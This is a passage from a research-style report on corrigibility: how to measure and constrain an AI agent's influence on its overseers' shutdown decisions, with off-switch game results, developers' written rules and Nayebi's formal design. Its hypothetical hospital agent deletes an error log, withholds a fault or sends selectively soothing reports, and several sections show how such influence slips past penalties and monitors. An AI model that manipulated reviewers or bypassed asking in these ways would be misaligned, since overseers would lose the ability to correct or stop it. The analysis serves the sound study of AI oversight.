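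Choosing how the hypothetical reviewer learns the facts is also difficult. The agent may have millions of lines of logs, more than anyone could take in. The way it presents the facts also affects the reviewer's decision. A reviewer who read that the fault affected 0.2% of records might stop the agent 65% of the time, while one who read about a particular patient might stop it 90% of the time. As with the wind-down procedure, the designer would need to fix the format in advance, for example as a standard fault report. Otherwise, the agent would choose the description that gives the lower baseline.

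The baseline also depends on what the agent has found out. If the agent never checks the dosage units, then as far as it knows, an informed reviewer would stop it only 10% of the time, and its usual report has zero influence. The designer would therefore have to require particular checks, as with the duty to undo known tampering.

### When more information means less deference

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that a better-informed overseer is not always easier for an agent to defer to, even when the agent wants exactly what the overseer wants.

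Garber and colleagues build on the off-switch game, an earlier model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. An AI assistant can take an action, ask a person for permission or switch itself off, and the assistant and the person receive the same payoff. In the earlier model, the person knows everything the assistant knows. If the person is also rational, the assistant never gains by avoiding shutdown. In Garber and colleagues' version, each can know something the other does not.

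In one example, the assistant has written code to delete some files. The code is equally likely to be type A or type B, and only the assistant knows which. The person's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the assistant does not know which. The table gives the payoff for running the code. The payoff for not running it is 0.

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
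| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, the person can see only whether the version number begins with 1 or 2. The best plan is for the assistant always to ask and the person to allow the code only on version 2.0. The average payoff is 1.

Now the person can see the full version number. If the assistant still always asks, the person does best to allow the code on 1.1 and 2.0, for an average of 7/6, or about 1.17. But the assistant can do better by running type A without asking and asking only about type B. A request then tells the person that the code is type B, so they can block it on version 1.0 and avoid the loss of 5. This raises the average to 4/3, or about 1.33. The assistant now asks half as often, even though the person knows more than before.

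The assistant skips the question because asking is its only way to send information. If it could state the type, it would always ask, the person would block only the two combinations that lose money, and the average would be 5/3, or about 1.67. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, there is an optimal plan in which it defers every time. If it can pass on only part of this, allowing it more possible messages can make it defer less.

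In the same example, the informed-overseer baseline is what a person who knew both the version and the type would do. That person would block two of the six combinations, or 33%. If the assistant runs type A without asking, the person blocks only one, or 17%. The influence is about −17 percentage points, so a one-sided constraint forbids the plan. If the assistant cannot state the type, it has to go back to always asking, and the constraint lowers the average payoff by 0.17.

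Always asking without stating the type passes the test, because the constraint depends only on how often the person blocks the code, and they again block two of the six combinations. But they block the wrong two. The person blocks both types on version 1.0, although type A would have earned 1, and allows type A on version 1.1, which loses 2.

Garber and colleagues also consider a person who draws no conclusions from the assistant's decision to ask. Giving such a person more information can lower the payoff, so even a helpful assistant could have a reason to keep them less informed.

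These results assume that the assistant and the person play a single round and that asking carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. The results suggest that the hospital should let the agent report what it knows in enough detail, since an agent that can only raise or withhold an alarm may have a reason to bypass even a well-informed reviewer.

### Developers' written rules

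AI developers have written rules about honesty and shutdown that do not measure influence. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes a new principle on human oversight in OpenAI's Model Spec. GPT must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut down a model, and must obey instructions to pause or stop work. It must not hide or falsify relevant information, directly or indirectly. If it disagrees with an authorised decision or notices signs of dangerous or hidden behaviour, it should say so through legitimate channels where they exist. The principle has the highest rank, so no instruction in a conversation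 can override it. The previous version, from August, told models not to make avoiding shutdown a goal but had no separate principle on supporting oversight.

Under these rules, the hospital agent may not leave out the fault, however that affects its chance of being stopped. It may explain the false alarm and argue openly for staying on, but it may not use blackmail. Someone still has to judge which information is relevant. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, according to 日本時事新聞.

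*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that GPT should consider how people might respond to relevant information and may bring it to their attention, but should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. The same applies to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself. If the hospital agent predicts that an informed reviewer would let it continue, it still has to inform the reviewer and wait for the decision. An informed-overseer baseline is compatible with this if it determines only what the agent must disclose and leaves the decision to the real reviewer.

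Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* allows Claude to decline work it disagrees with, as a conscientious objector. But Claude should not use illegitimate means to prevent an appropriate person from stopping an action or pausing the model. This rule restricts how Claude may influence a shutdown decision, not how much, so an honest argument for staying on is acceptable even if it changes the decision.

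The constitution lets Claude decline a task without explaining why. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes the relevant passage, which also requires Claude to be open about not doing all or part of a task and forbids it to pass off deliberately poor work as its best. Suppose the hospital agent refuses to migrate the dosage records because it has found the fault. Under that passage alone, it could report that it left the records out without mentioning the fault. The reviewer would know that the work was incomplete, but not that the records already copied might be dangerous.

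## How does one recent formal design set its baselines?

The developers' rules describe conduct and leave people to judge whether a model has followed them. Nayebi puts similar rules into mathematical form and proves that an agent built on them accepts shutdown. The design uses baselines for how well the off-switch works, how much control people have lost, and how well off people are, but it never measures shutdown influence directly.

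### Five ranked terms

Nayebi starts from a single round of Garber and colleagues' version of the off-switch game, in which acting without asking bypasses the off-switch. An assistant that asks waits for the person to reply ON or OFF, and it may attach a message, which can be empty. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five terms:

*α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅*

- **Deference (*U₁*):** +1 if the assistant waits, −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off.
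- **Switch access (*U₂*):** minus the amount by which the assistant's move changes the chance that the switch works, compared with a no-op.
- **Truthfulness (*U₃*):** +1 if every sentence the assistant sends is true, −1 otherwise.
- **Low impact (*U₄*):** minus the average change in a set of other measures, compared with the same no-op. This is a version of AUP that uses the assistant's beliefs about the world.
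- **Task reward (*U₅*):** how well the task goes, between −*B* and *B*.

The weights get smaller from α₁ to α₅ and must also meet three conditions, where *c* is the smallest penalty above zero that the low-impact term can give:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + *B*α₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + *B*α₅
- α₄ > 2*B*α₅/*c*

If *B* is 1 and *c* is 0.5, for example, weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 meet all three.

The single-step theorem states that every optimal assistant then waits whenever it can, does not change the chance that the switch works, says nothing false and keeps its impact at zero. Within those limits, it maximises task reward. In a talk in January 2026, Nayebi pointed out that this holds whatever the person does. So the assistant keeps asking even in the cases where Garber and colleagues found that the person being better informed gave it a reason not to.

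The proof relies mainly on deference. Nayebi argues that waiting never disables the switch, so *U₂* is zero for any assistant that always waits. α₂ does not appear in any of the three conditions. With the example weights, a 10-percentage-point drop in the chance that the switch works incurs a penalty of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, while the task term can vary by 2. So the switch-access term on its own is a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. A designer can add the same measure to the low-impact term, where the condition on α₄ protects it.

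Under this design, the hospital agent could not delete the error log without asking the reviewer first. That protection needs no baseline, but it requires someone to approve every action.

The other parts of the design do need baselines:

| Quantity | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Chance that the switch works, and the other impact measures | The same measures after a one-step no-op |
| Expected loss of control, in a game with many rounds | Expected loss of control after a no-op in the same round |
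| Benefit to people over the whole game | Shutdown at the very start |

### A working switch and a pressed switch

Nayebi does not work through a case like the hospital, but the definitions give a clear result for it. The switch-access term depends on whether an OFF reply would turn the agent off, not on whether the reviewer would send one. Suppose the agent's report is so soothing that the chance of the reviewer ordering a stop falls from 10% to 2%. The term stays at zero because the stop command works as well as before.

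The version published in February 2026 adds a measure to the low-impact term that comes closer:

*u(S) = max P(the agent is off within k steps, starting from state S)*

Here the agent takes only no-ops, and the maximum covers every possible policy for the rest of the world, including the people. Nayebi sets *k* to 1 and describes the measure as penalising any increase or decrease in the chance that someone presses OFF. But because of the maximum, the measure uses the highest chance that *any* behaviour outside the agent could produce. If the agent reassures a reviewer, the reviewer could still press the switch, so the measure does not change.

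The table applies both measures to four invented cases.

| What the agent does | Chance that the switch works | Highest possible chance of shutdown | Chance that the reviewer orders a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disables the stop command | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | No change |
| Locks everyone out of the control page | No change | 100% → 0% | No change |
| Reassures the reviewer with selective facts | No change | No change | 10% → 2% |
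| Repairs a faulty stop command | 70% → 100% | 70% → 100% | No change |

The agent needs approval for all of these except the reassurance, which is only a message. The reassurance is therefore the only kind of interference that deference does not cover, and it is also the one that both measures miss.

A designer could replace the maximum with a prediction of what the actual reviewer will do. That would catch the reassurance, but it would also create a two-sided constraint with a stepwise inaction baseline. Because low impact ranks above the task, the hospital agent's best option would then be to stay silent.

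### The penalty on repair

The switch-access term takes the absolute value of the change, so it penalises improving the switch as much as damaging it. Repairing the faulty stop command in the table gives *U₂* a value of −0.3, which is a penalty of 2.4 with the example weights. The task term can gain at most 2, so the agent would not propose the repair even if the hospital wanted it.

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent to tend to repair a broken shutdown button, but Nayebi's list of their criteria leaves this out. Nayebi notes that the absolute-value term preserves access to shutdown without maximising it, so the agent has no incentive to accumulate options. An agent that maximised access might install stop buttons throughout the hospital. Counting only reductions in access, with max(baseline − current, 0), would permit the repair without rewarding extra buttons.

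The repair also shows that the proof assumes, without stating it, that no approved action ever affects the switch. Waiting does not change the switch, but if the person replies ON, the agent carries out the action it proposed, which might change it. Without this assumption, *U₂* would be nonzero for some agents that wait.

### Two corrections

The first version of the paper, from July 2025, had a more basic fault in the switch-access term. Nayebi defined the shutdown states as all states that could follow when the assistant switches itself off, or when it waits and the person replies OFF. The switch counted as working if waiting and receiving an OFF reply led to one of these states.

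By definition, the switch counts as working in every state, so *U₂* is zero even for an agent that has cut the wire. Suppose the stop command is broken, and the hospital agent keeps copying records after the reviewer replies OFF. The resulting state still counts as a shutdown state because it follows an OFF reply. The theorem holds only because deference already determines what the agent does.

The published version fixes this by giving each state a flag that marks the agent as ON or OFF. The shutdown states are now those in which the flag is OFF. A broken command leaves the flag at ON, so the switch correctly counts as broken.

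The same version changes the no-op. In 2025, Nayebi compared the agent's move with a symbolic inaction that froze the whole world. Suppose a technician is about to repair the faulty stop command. The frozen baseline stays at 70% while the real chance rises to 100%, so the agent is penalised for the technician's work and has a reason to prevent it. This is environment interference. In the published version, the world keeps changing during the no-op, which makes it a stepwise inaction baseline. The repair now happens in the baseline too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it.

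The new baseline still misses delayed effects, such as those of a software update that will disable the stop command two days after the reviewer approves it.

### Saying nothing false

An assistant that sends no message gets the full +1 for truthfulness, because it has said nothing false. In the 2025 proof, Nayebi explicitly lets the assistant replace a lie with either a true sentence or an empty message. The hospital agent could therefore ask permission to continue without mentioning the fault.

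The truthfulness term scores each sentence by whether it is true, so an honest mistake counts the same as a lie, which discourages warnings. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that it has found a fault. If it says there is a fault, its expected truthfulness falls from 1 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and with a weight of 6 it loses 2.4. The task term can again gain at most 2, so the agent says nothing. It could avoid the risk by reporting only what it observed, such as two dosage totals that do not match.

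Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can leave out crucial information. The published version relies on the low-impact term to block statements that are true but misleading and lead towards irreversible outcomes. But the term can block only statements that change one of its measures, and selective reassurance changes neither measure in the table.

Among the messages that remain, the assistant chooses the one with the highest expected task reward, given how the person is likely to respond. Suppose all the hospital agent's possible messages have zero impact, and the task reward is 1 if the work continues and 0 if the reviewer stops it. The usual report then has an expected reward of 0.9, silence 0.4 and a truthful report of the fault 0.2, so the agent sends the usual report.

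In the game, however, the assistant and the person have the same payoff. If continuing with the fault is worth −1 to both, the three messages are worth −0.9, −0.4 and −0.2, and the assistant reports the fault. The design therefore leads the assistant to disclose the fault only if the task reward already includes the harm.

### Risk scores for many rounds

In the multi-round game, the agent must not disable, hide or press the switch, and the expected effect of its action on the control meter must be no worse than that of a no-op. Because the noise in the meter averages zero, this comparison depends only on the risk values the designer assigned to the action and the no-op.

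If the no-op has a risk score of zero, the rule forbids every action that scores higher, even copying one record at 0.001. If the designer scores the no-op at 0.2 because abandoning a database switchover is dangerous, the rule permits any action that scores 0.2 or less. A single score for "send the evening report" would also treat honest and misleading reports alike. In the published version, the meter is only a mathematical device for proving a bound, so it does not track how much oversight people have lost.

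Nayebi also bounds the chance that an imperfect agent ever acts without approval, lies or has an impact above zero. The bound allows for errors in the learned terms and in the agent's planning, and grows in proportion to them. But over *T* rounds it also grows with the sum

*1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)*

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.05 and the bound for one round is one in a million. Over five rounds it rises to about 17%, and over six it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

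A discount factor of 0.05 may look artificially low, but the theorem's conditions require something close to it. They require three safety margins, which measure how far the weights exceed their minimum, to be larger than

*2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)*

One of the margins, *c*α₄ − 2*B*α₅, is always smaller than α₄. The sum in brackets is more than four times α₄, because the other three safety weights are larger. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, and the other margins lower this limit to 1/11. At γ = 1/11, a reward one round away counts for 9% of an immediate one, whereas the AUP experiments used a discount factor of 0.996. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards when γ is too high for the weights alone to satisfy the condition.

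### Shutdown at the start

Accepting shutdown does not guarantee that an agent does any good. Nayebi proves this with an example in which an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the person always approves the action. The assistant waits, tells the truth and has no unnecessary impact, but the action still goes ahead and the result is −2. Conversely, an assistant can benefit the person without being corrigible if it disables its off switch and does something useful.

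To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution. For many rounds, the net benefit is

*total utility in the actual game − total utility if the agent had shut down at the start*

with later rounds discounted in both totals. This baseline is fixed before the agent has done anything, so the agent cannot improve its score by making itself indispensable.

The formula also values every round of shutdown as if the world were still in its starting state. If the old database is going to fail next month, the baseline leaves out that failure and makes the agent look less useful than it is. If the staff would have bought a better system, the baseline leaves that out too and makes the agent look more useful than it is.

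The theorem's only assumption about the value of shutdown is that it is not harmful on average, so the guarantee has to allow for the best possible baseline. With no errors, the theorem guarantees a net benefit of at least (*g* − *B*) × *C*, where *g* is the lowest expected task utility in any round without a safety failure and *C* is the sum of the discount factors. If *g* is 6, *B* is 10 and γ is 0.05, the guarantee is (6 − 10) × 1.05 = −4.2, which allows the agent to leave people worse off than shutdown would.

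Nayebi states that the result is informative when *g* is at least *B*. But in the definition, *g* is the utility of a single round, which cannot exceed *B*, so every round would have to reach the maximum. Even then, any error would push the guarantee below zero. (In the accompanying text, *g* is a total over time, which could exceed *B*.) A hospital that knew shutdown was worth at most 2 per round could use 2 in place of *B* and get a guarantee of +4.2.

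### From proofs to agents

Nayebi called the 2025 version the first implementable framework for corrigibility. The published version calls it the first complete formal solution, but warns that it is not a ready-made solution for current language models. Neither version reports an experiment, nor does the January 2026 talk. *Corrigibility Transformation* argues that existing work has not specified goals that are both corrigible and competitive with alternatives. An agent that needs approval for every action would have trouble competing with one that does not.

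Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one modified by an attacker, will ever break the rules. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible but would miss an alert filter that starts working after the last step checked.

A hospital using the design would first have to estimate what would happen if the agent did nothing for one step. Nayebi suggests leaving this estimate to separate monitors. The agent's own policy does not determine that baseline, so the agent could not lower the standard by planning to behave badly.

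## Can an agent work out what its overseers would have done?

The probabilities in the hospital example, such as a 10% chance of a stop after ordinary work and 60% after silence, were assumed. A real agent, or a monitor watching it, would have to estimate them. The chance of a stop given the agent's actual conduct is an ordinary forecast that can be checked against the reviewer's decisions. The baseline is harder to estimate because it usually concerns something that didn't happen.

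### What each baseline demands

A no-op baseline seems to be the least demanding option. Krakovna, writing as Vika, noted that it requires only a partial model of the world. In a deterministic gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues use a function that takes any state and returns the next state if the agent stays idle. Applying it repeatedly gives the whole rollout.

For the hospital, that function has to include the reviewer. An untouched database will predictably look the same tomorrow. The reviewer's reaction to an evening without a report is much harder to predict, because the agent normally works and the hospital has few such evenings on record.

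Using a reference policy as the baseline generally requires a full model of whatever the reference might do and how people would respond. The hospital can run last year's agent on a copy of the database to see what report it would have written, but it can't show the reviewer both reports on the same night and get two independent decisions.

Predicting the reviewer's decision is easier if the reference is ordinary work, because the hospital's records show how often the reviewer stops such work. No prediction is needed when the agent does exactly what the reference would do in the same situation, because its influence is then zero however the reviewer behaves.

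An agent-absent baseline requires a model of how events would have gone if the agent had never been there. Lindner and colleagues point out that this differs from inaction because an agent can affect its surroundings just by being present. The hospital could compare itself with similar hospitals that never had an agent, but those hospitals differ in other ways. Non-obstruction requires even more information, including the plan a person would follow for every goal they might have.

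An informed-overseer baseline needs a model of people's judgement, including how they would weigh facts they have never seen.

### Average effects and single occasions

Suppose the hospital chooses at random each evening whether the agent's report goes out by email or by phone:

- **Known:** Over many evenings, the reviewer stops the agent half the time after an email and half the time after a call.
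- **Unknown:** Tonight the agent sent an email and kept running, and a call might or might not have led to a stop.

The average effect of calling instead of emailing is zero, but the method might never change a decision or might reverse every one. More such evenings cannot show which is true, because each evening shows the outcome of either calling or emailing, not both.

Shutdown influence is an average, so a constraint that the agent applies before acting does not require knowing what the overseers would have done in a particular case. An investigator might want to know this afterwards, though. Suppose the agent deleted the error log on the night of the fault, which lowered the chance of a stop from 10% to 2%, and it is still running the next morning. The chance that the reviewer would have stopped it with the log intact is then between 8% and 10%, so a rule that punished only proven escapes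 from shutdown would hardly ever apply.

Lindner and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet built an impact measure that compares probabilities instead of specific courses of events. They also warned that better prediction can make an agent less willing to act, because it foresees more of the small consequences of each action. For example, an agent that could forecast the probability of the reviewer's decision to a hundredth of a percentage point would find that almost any change of wording breaks a two-sided constraint with no tolerance, while an agent with less precise forecasts would see no difference and proceed.

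### Keeping track of elapsed time

The initial inaction baseline changes over time. Suppose the vase on Krakovna's conveyor belt would break at step 3, but the agent lifts it off at step 1. The agent sees the same intact vase at steps 2 and 5. In the baseline, the vase is intact at step 2 and broken at step 5, so an agent that sees only the current state cannot tell whether an intact vase departs from the baseline.

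Many reinforcement learning methods assume the Markov property, meaning that the current state contains everything relevant to the next step. The initial inaction baseline lacks this property. One of Vika's suggestions is to draw one baseline state at random from the no-op rollout and use it throughout. A designer could also add a step counter to what the agent observes.

Counting the days is easy, but someone also has to work out what the reviewer would think after weeks of an idle agent. The earlier example assumed that the chance of a stop would stay at 20%. If it would really have fallen by half a percentage point per idle day as the reviewer relaxed, the baseline would be 10% after 20 days. An agent whose current chance of a stop is 10% has an influence of −10 points under the first assumption and zero under the second. With a stepwise baseline, the same mistake would change the result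 by half a point.

### How many evenings would it take?

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether a new report format changes the chance of a stop from 10% to 11%. It uses each format on half of the evenings, chosen at random. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of evenings needed for each format is roughly

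*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two chances, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% levels. This gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0979) / 0.0001, or about 14,700 evenings per format. (A simpler version that uses 0.09 for both formats gives about 14,100.) At one decision per evening, the experiment would take about 80 years.

| Change in the chance of a stop | Evenings per condition | Total time at one decision per evening |
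|---|---|---|
| 10% to 11% | 14,700 | 80 years |
| 10% to 7% | 1,350 | 7 years |
| 10% to 2% | 135 | 9 months |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 | 260 years |

The last row may be closest to real life, where people rarely shut down a working agent. Halving a small chance of shutdown is a serious loss of oversight, but it hardly shows in the records.

The third row shows how large an effect deleting the error log has. Nine months is feasible, but the hospital would have to let the agent delete the log on 135 nights with serious faults. The reviewer might also change or leave during that time.

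Records alone are therefore not enough to enforce a constraint against small effects. If the constraint forbids only changes that someone has detected, the agent could lower its chance of being stopped by a percentage point or two for years, but requiring proof that an action doesn't affect that chance would forbid nearly every action.

### Planted tests and recorded interventions

A quicker method is to plant test cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers had to approve or refuse a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Even with this many testers, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way.

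The result suggests that the two baselines can differ widely. The real overseers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while an informed-overseer baseline would presumably be close to 100%, because someone who had read and understood the command would almost always have refused it. However, refusing a command is different from shutting down an agent, and the testers weren't working on their own projects.

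The rate also depends on the kind of decision. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The hospital could not apply a figure for one kind of decision to another.

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, trained models to predict interventions directly. They recorded 20 people each doing 20 web tasks with an agent. At every step, the model received the current screen, the history and the agent's proposed action, and predicted whether the person would intervene. Training raised accuracy by 61.4–63.4% relative to the untrained models.

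This is closer to what a shutdown constraint needs, but there are two gaps. People stepped in at about one step in eight, and Guo and colleagues left out the users who rarely intervened, a group that may include many overseers. The models also output only one of two labels, for asking the user or continuing. If deleting the log lowers the chance of a stop from 10% to 2% and the predictor outputs "continue" in both cases, the deletion appears to have no influence, so a designer would need accurate probabilities.

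### Can a language model stand in for the reviewer?

A digital twin is a language model that has detailed information about a particular person and answers questions as that person would. If a twin of the reviewer were accurate, an agent could give it both the usual report and the truthful one and compare the twin's decisions.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies, they compared the twins with the real people on 164 outcomes. The twins' accuracy, measured as 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, was 0.748, only slightly above the 0.734 scored by a model with no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between people and their twins was only 0.20.

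A model can thus have a low average error and still fail to predict individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem with personality questionnaires, where many models gave answers close to what people in general would say. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

For a shutdown constraint, the effect of changing the report matters more than the reviewer's general opinions. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, examined this kind of effect in 12 behavioural experiments, each with two conditions. In an experiment on how framing a choice affects decisions, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in the LLM twins. But the twins barely predicted which people would respond above or below the average for their condition, with a correlation of 0.003 in that experiment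 and a median of 0.028 across all 12.

The average effects were not reliable either. In four of the 12 experiments, the twins' effect went in the opposite direction from people's. That is the worst kind of error for a one-sided constraint, because it makes a reduction in the chance of shutdown look like an increase.

Wang and colleagues also calculated how many human observations the twins could replace. With unlimited predictions, the fraction saved is at most the square of the correlation. At the median correlation of 0.028, the hospital would save about 12 of its 14,700 evenings per format. Those twins used GPT-4.1-mini, an older model. In a second test with newer models, on how partisans think the other side sees them, the best saving was 6.9%, which would leave about 13,700 evenings.

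A hospital could train a model on its reviewer's past decisions about this agent, which would be better data than answers to a general questionnaire. That should help on routine nights, but less at the first serious fault, when there are no similar decisions to learn from.

### Estimating preferences without the system

Designers of recommender systems face a related problem. A system that chooses which videos or articles people see may change what they like, and to limit this, designers need to know how those preferences would have developed without the system's influence. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) first describes an ideal baseline, in which users could see and process all the available content and fully control how their preferences develop. Nobody has data on such users, so the paper instead uses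 the preferences people would form with a recommender that picks at random.

They tested the idea on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. A model learned from 7,500 recorded sequences of recommendations and choices, then predicted how preferences would change under recommenders it had not seen. It predicted well how preferences would change on average under random recommendations.

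The estimates were much less accurate for a recommender that moved users' preferences far from that baseline. One measure was how much users would have valued the recommended items if their preferences had developed under random recommendations. A system trained on the learned model to maximise engagement alone had a true score of −1.83 but an estimated score of +1.48. For a system also penalised for shifting preferences, the true score was 4.43 and the estimate was 4.41.

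When Carroll and colleagues added this measure to two others, the estimated total for the unpenalised system was 7.17, more than double the true value of 3.36. The model still ranked the two systems correctly, which is enough for choosing the better of two recommenders. But a constraint on shutdown influence depends on whether each action falls above or below a fixed limit, and an error of this size could put an action on the wrong side.

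### Overseers who react to the agent's policy

The reviewer responds to what a report implies, which depends on the kind of agent that wrote it. Suppose serious faults occur on one night in ten, and the reviewer stops the agent whenever they think the chance of a fault is above 5%. If the agent reports every fault, its usual report means there is no fault, and the reviewer lets it run. But if the agent sends the usual report every night, whether or not there is a fault, that report leaves a 10% chance of one, and a reviewer who knows this stops the agent.

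In Nayebi's version of vigilance, the person likewise uses an expectation that depends on the assistant's policy to judge whether to order a stop. Real users also respond to an agent's past conduct. Guo and colleagues found that people sometimes stopped a web agent before it made a mistake, particularly in tasks they had already repeated because of earlier errors.

This can make the baseline circular. If the baseline is silence, a one-sided constraint at first forbids ordinary work, then permits it once the reviewer is used to silent evenings. But when the agent starts reporting again, the reviewer gradually comes to find silence alarming, and the constraint forbids the work again.

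The agent might settle on reporting just often enough that silence leads to a stop 10% of the time, the same as ordinary work. To find that rate, it would need to know both how the reviewer reacts on a given evening and how the reviewer's beliefs change with the agent's habits. A designer can avoid the cycle by fixing the policy the reviewer is assumed to expect, but the baseline may then rely on expectations the reviewer no longer has.

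### Estimates that favour the agent

Under a one-sided constraint, an agent gains by underestimating the baseline. If it estimates a 2% chance of being stopped after ordinary work instead of 10%, deleting the log appears to have no influence. It could get a low estimate by choosing which past evenings count as similar, or by choosing when to act. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An agent that saved a risky step for late in the session would therefore get a lower baseline from an accurate estimate.

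Honest errors can favour the agent too. Suppose it knows 20 ways to make its report more soothing, and each lowers the chance of a stop by 8 percentage points. The constraint has a tolerance of 3 points. The agent's estimates are right on average, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. Each report then has about a 5% chance of passing by mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 62%. With 100 such reports, it is 99%. An agent that searches for the most rewarding conduct the constraint allows will tend to find these mistakes, even if it isn't trying to cheat.

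The designer could require the agent to assume the worst within a margin of error. A margin of 4.9 points covers 95% of the errors in the dangerous direction and reduces the chance that any of the 20 soothing reports passes to about 1%. But harmless conduct with zero influence would then fail about three times in four, because the estimates of its influence are just as uncertain. Ordinary work avoids this problem only when it is also the baseline, since the agent then has nothing to estimate.

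### Who else could estimate the baseline?

The hospital could ask the reviewer, "Would you have stopped the agent if it had sent a different report?" This is easy to do, but people may not know what they would have done, and a misled reviewer would base their answer on what the agent told them.

A separate monitor has less reason to favour the agent. It could use the hospital's records without letting the agent choose which evenings to include. But the agent should not be able to consult the monitor freely, or it could try different reports until it found one the monitor misjudged.

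The agent's developer could pool records from many customers. With 100 similar hospitals, the 80-year experiment would take about ten months, but the result would be an average over 100 reviewers and might not describe any of them. Developers also gain when their agents keep running, so an independent auditor may be a better choice to pool the records.

The hospital could estimate an informed-overseer baseline by giving a panel of reviewers a full fault report. If eight out of ten would stop the agent, the best estimate of the chance that an informed reviewer would stop it is 80%, with a plausible range of about 49% to 94%. But the panel can judge only the facts that the agent has disclosed, and once the agent has disclosed them, telling the actual reviewer is simpler.

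A rough estimate may be enough for deciding which facts to disclose. Overseers who know about the fault are 70 percentage points more likely to stop the agent, so a model of their decisions could be wrong by 20 points and still show that the fault matters. The same model would be too inaccurate to distinguish a legitimate choice of words from one that lowers the chance of a stop by 2 points.

### Are the signals cheap?

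Nayebi argued in the 2025 version of the paper that developers could obtain all five signals in the design from current language models at little expense:

- **Deference:** the probability that the model produces the marker that ends its output.
- **Switch access:** an estimate of the action's causal influence, or a KL-based measure of whether the off-switch remains reachable.
- **Truthfulness:** a check of the model's statements against retrieved documents.
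- **Low impact:** the distance between internal representations of the world, from a single run of the network.
- **Task reward:** an ordinary score learned from human or AI feedback.

These methods may take little compute, but they aren't necessarily accurate. A model can readily end its output without waiting for approval of its next action. Estimating causal influence requires predicting what would happen after a no-op, which is the difficult part. Retrieved documents can show whether a medicine exists, but probably not whether tonight's migration has mixed up the dosage units. A small distance between internal representations indicates a small effect on the hospital only if the representations capture what matters there.

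Nayebi acknowledges that the truthfulness and low-impact signals work at the length of a chat, about 4,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and that agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data. The proofs also assume reliable signals, and Nayebi describes obtaining them as a standard machine-learning problem. That may be fair for the off-switch, since engineers can repeatedly test whether a stop command works. But none of the five signals predicts whether a particular reviewer would have used the off-switch.

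### What must someone know?

The table lists what a designer would need in order to estimate the chance of a stop under each baseline. The agent-absent row uses people's readiness to stop a similar system.

| Baseline | What someone must know | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The chance of a stop when the agent began | Early decisions about the agent | Few decisions before conditions change |
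| Stepwise inaction | How overseers react if the agent does nothing from now on | Planned idle periods | Reactions depend on the agent's usual habits |
| Initial inaction | The starting conditions, the elapsed time and how overseers would have changed | Long idle periods in similar places | Errors grow as time passes |
| Agent-absent | How the organisation and its overseers would have developed without the agent | Similar organisations without one | No close match, and no agent there to stop |
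| Reference policy: ordinary work | How often overseers stop ordinary work in the same situation | Existing records | Rare situations have few records |
| Reference policy: another agent or a person | What the stand-in would do and how overseers would respond | Past records and runs on copied data | Overseers cannot judge both versions afresh |
| Informed overseer | The relevant facts and what people would decide if they knew them | Planted faults and review panels | The agent may be the only one with the facts |

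## Can the constraint be written without a baseline?

Every baseline in that table requires someone to predict what people would have decided. Several designs try to remove the agent's reason to influence the decision, so that nobody has to make that prediction or measure the influence. Soares and colleagues favour this approach on safety grounds. They compare penalties for manipulation to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. An agent that gains from avoiding shutdown still has a reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover.

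### Compensation for being shut down

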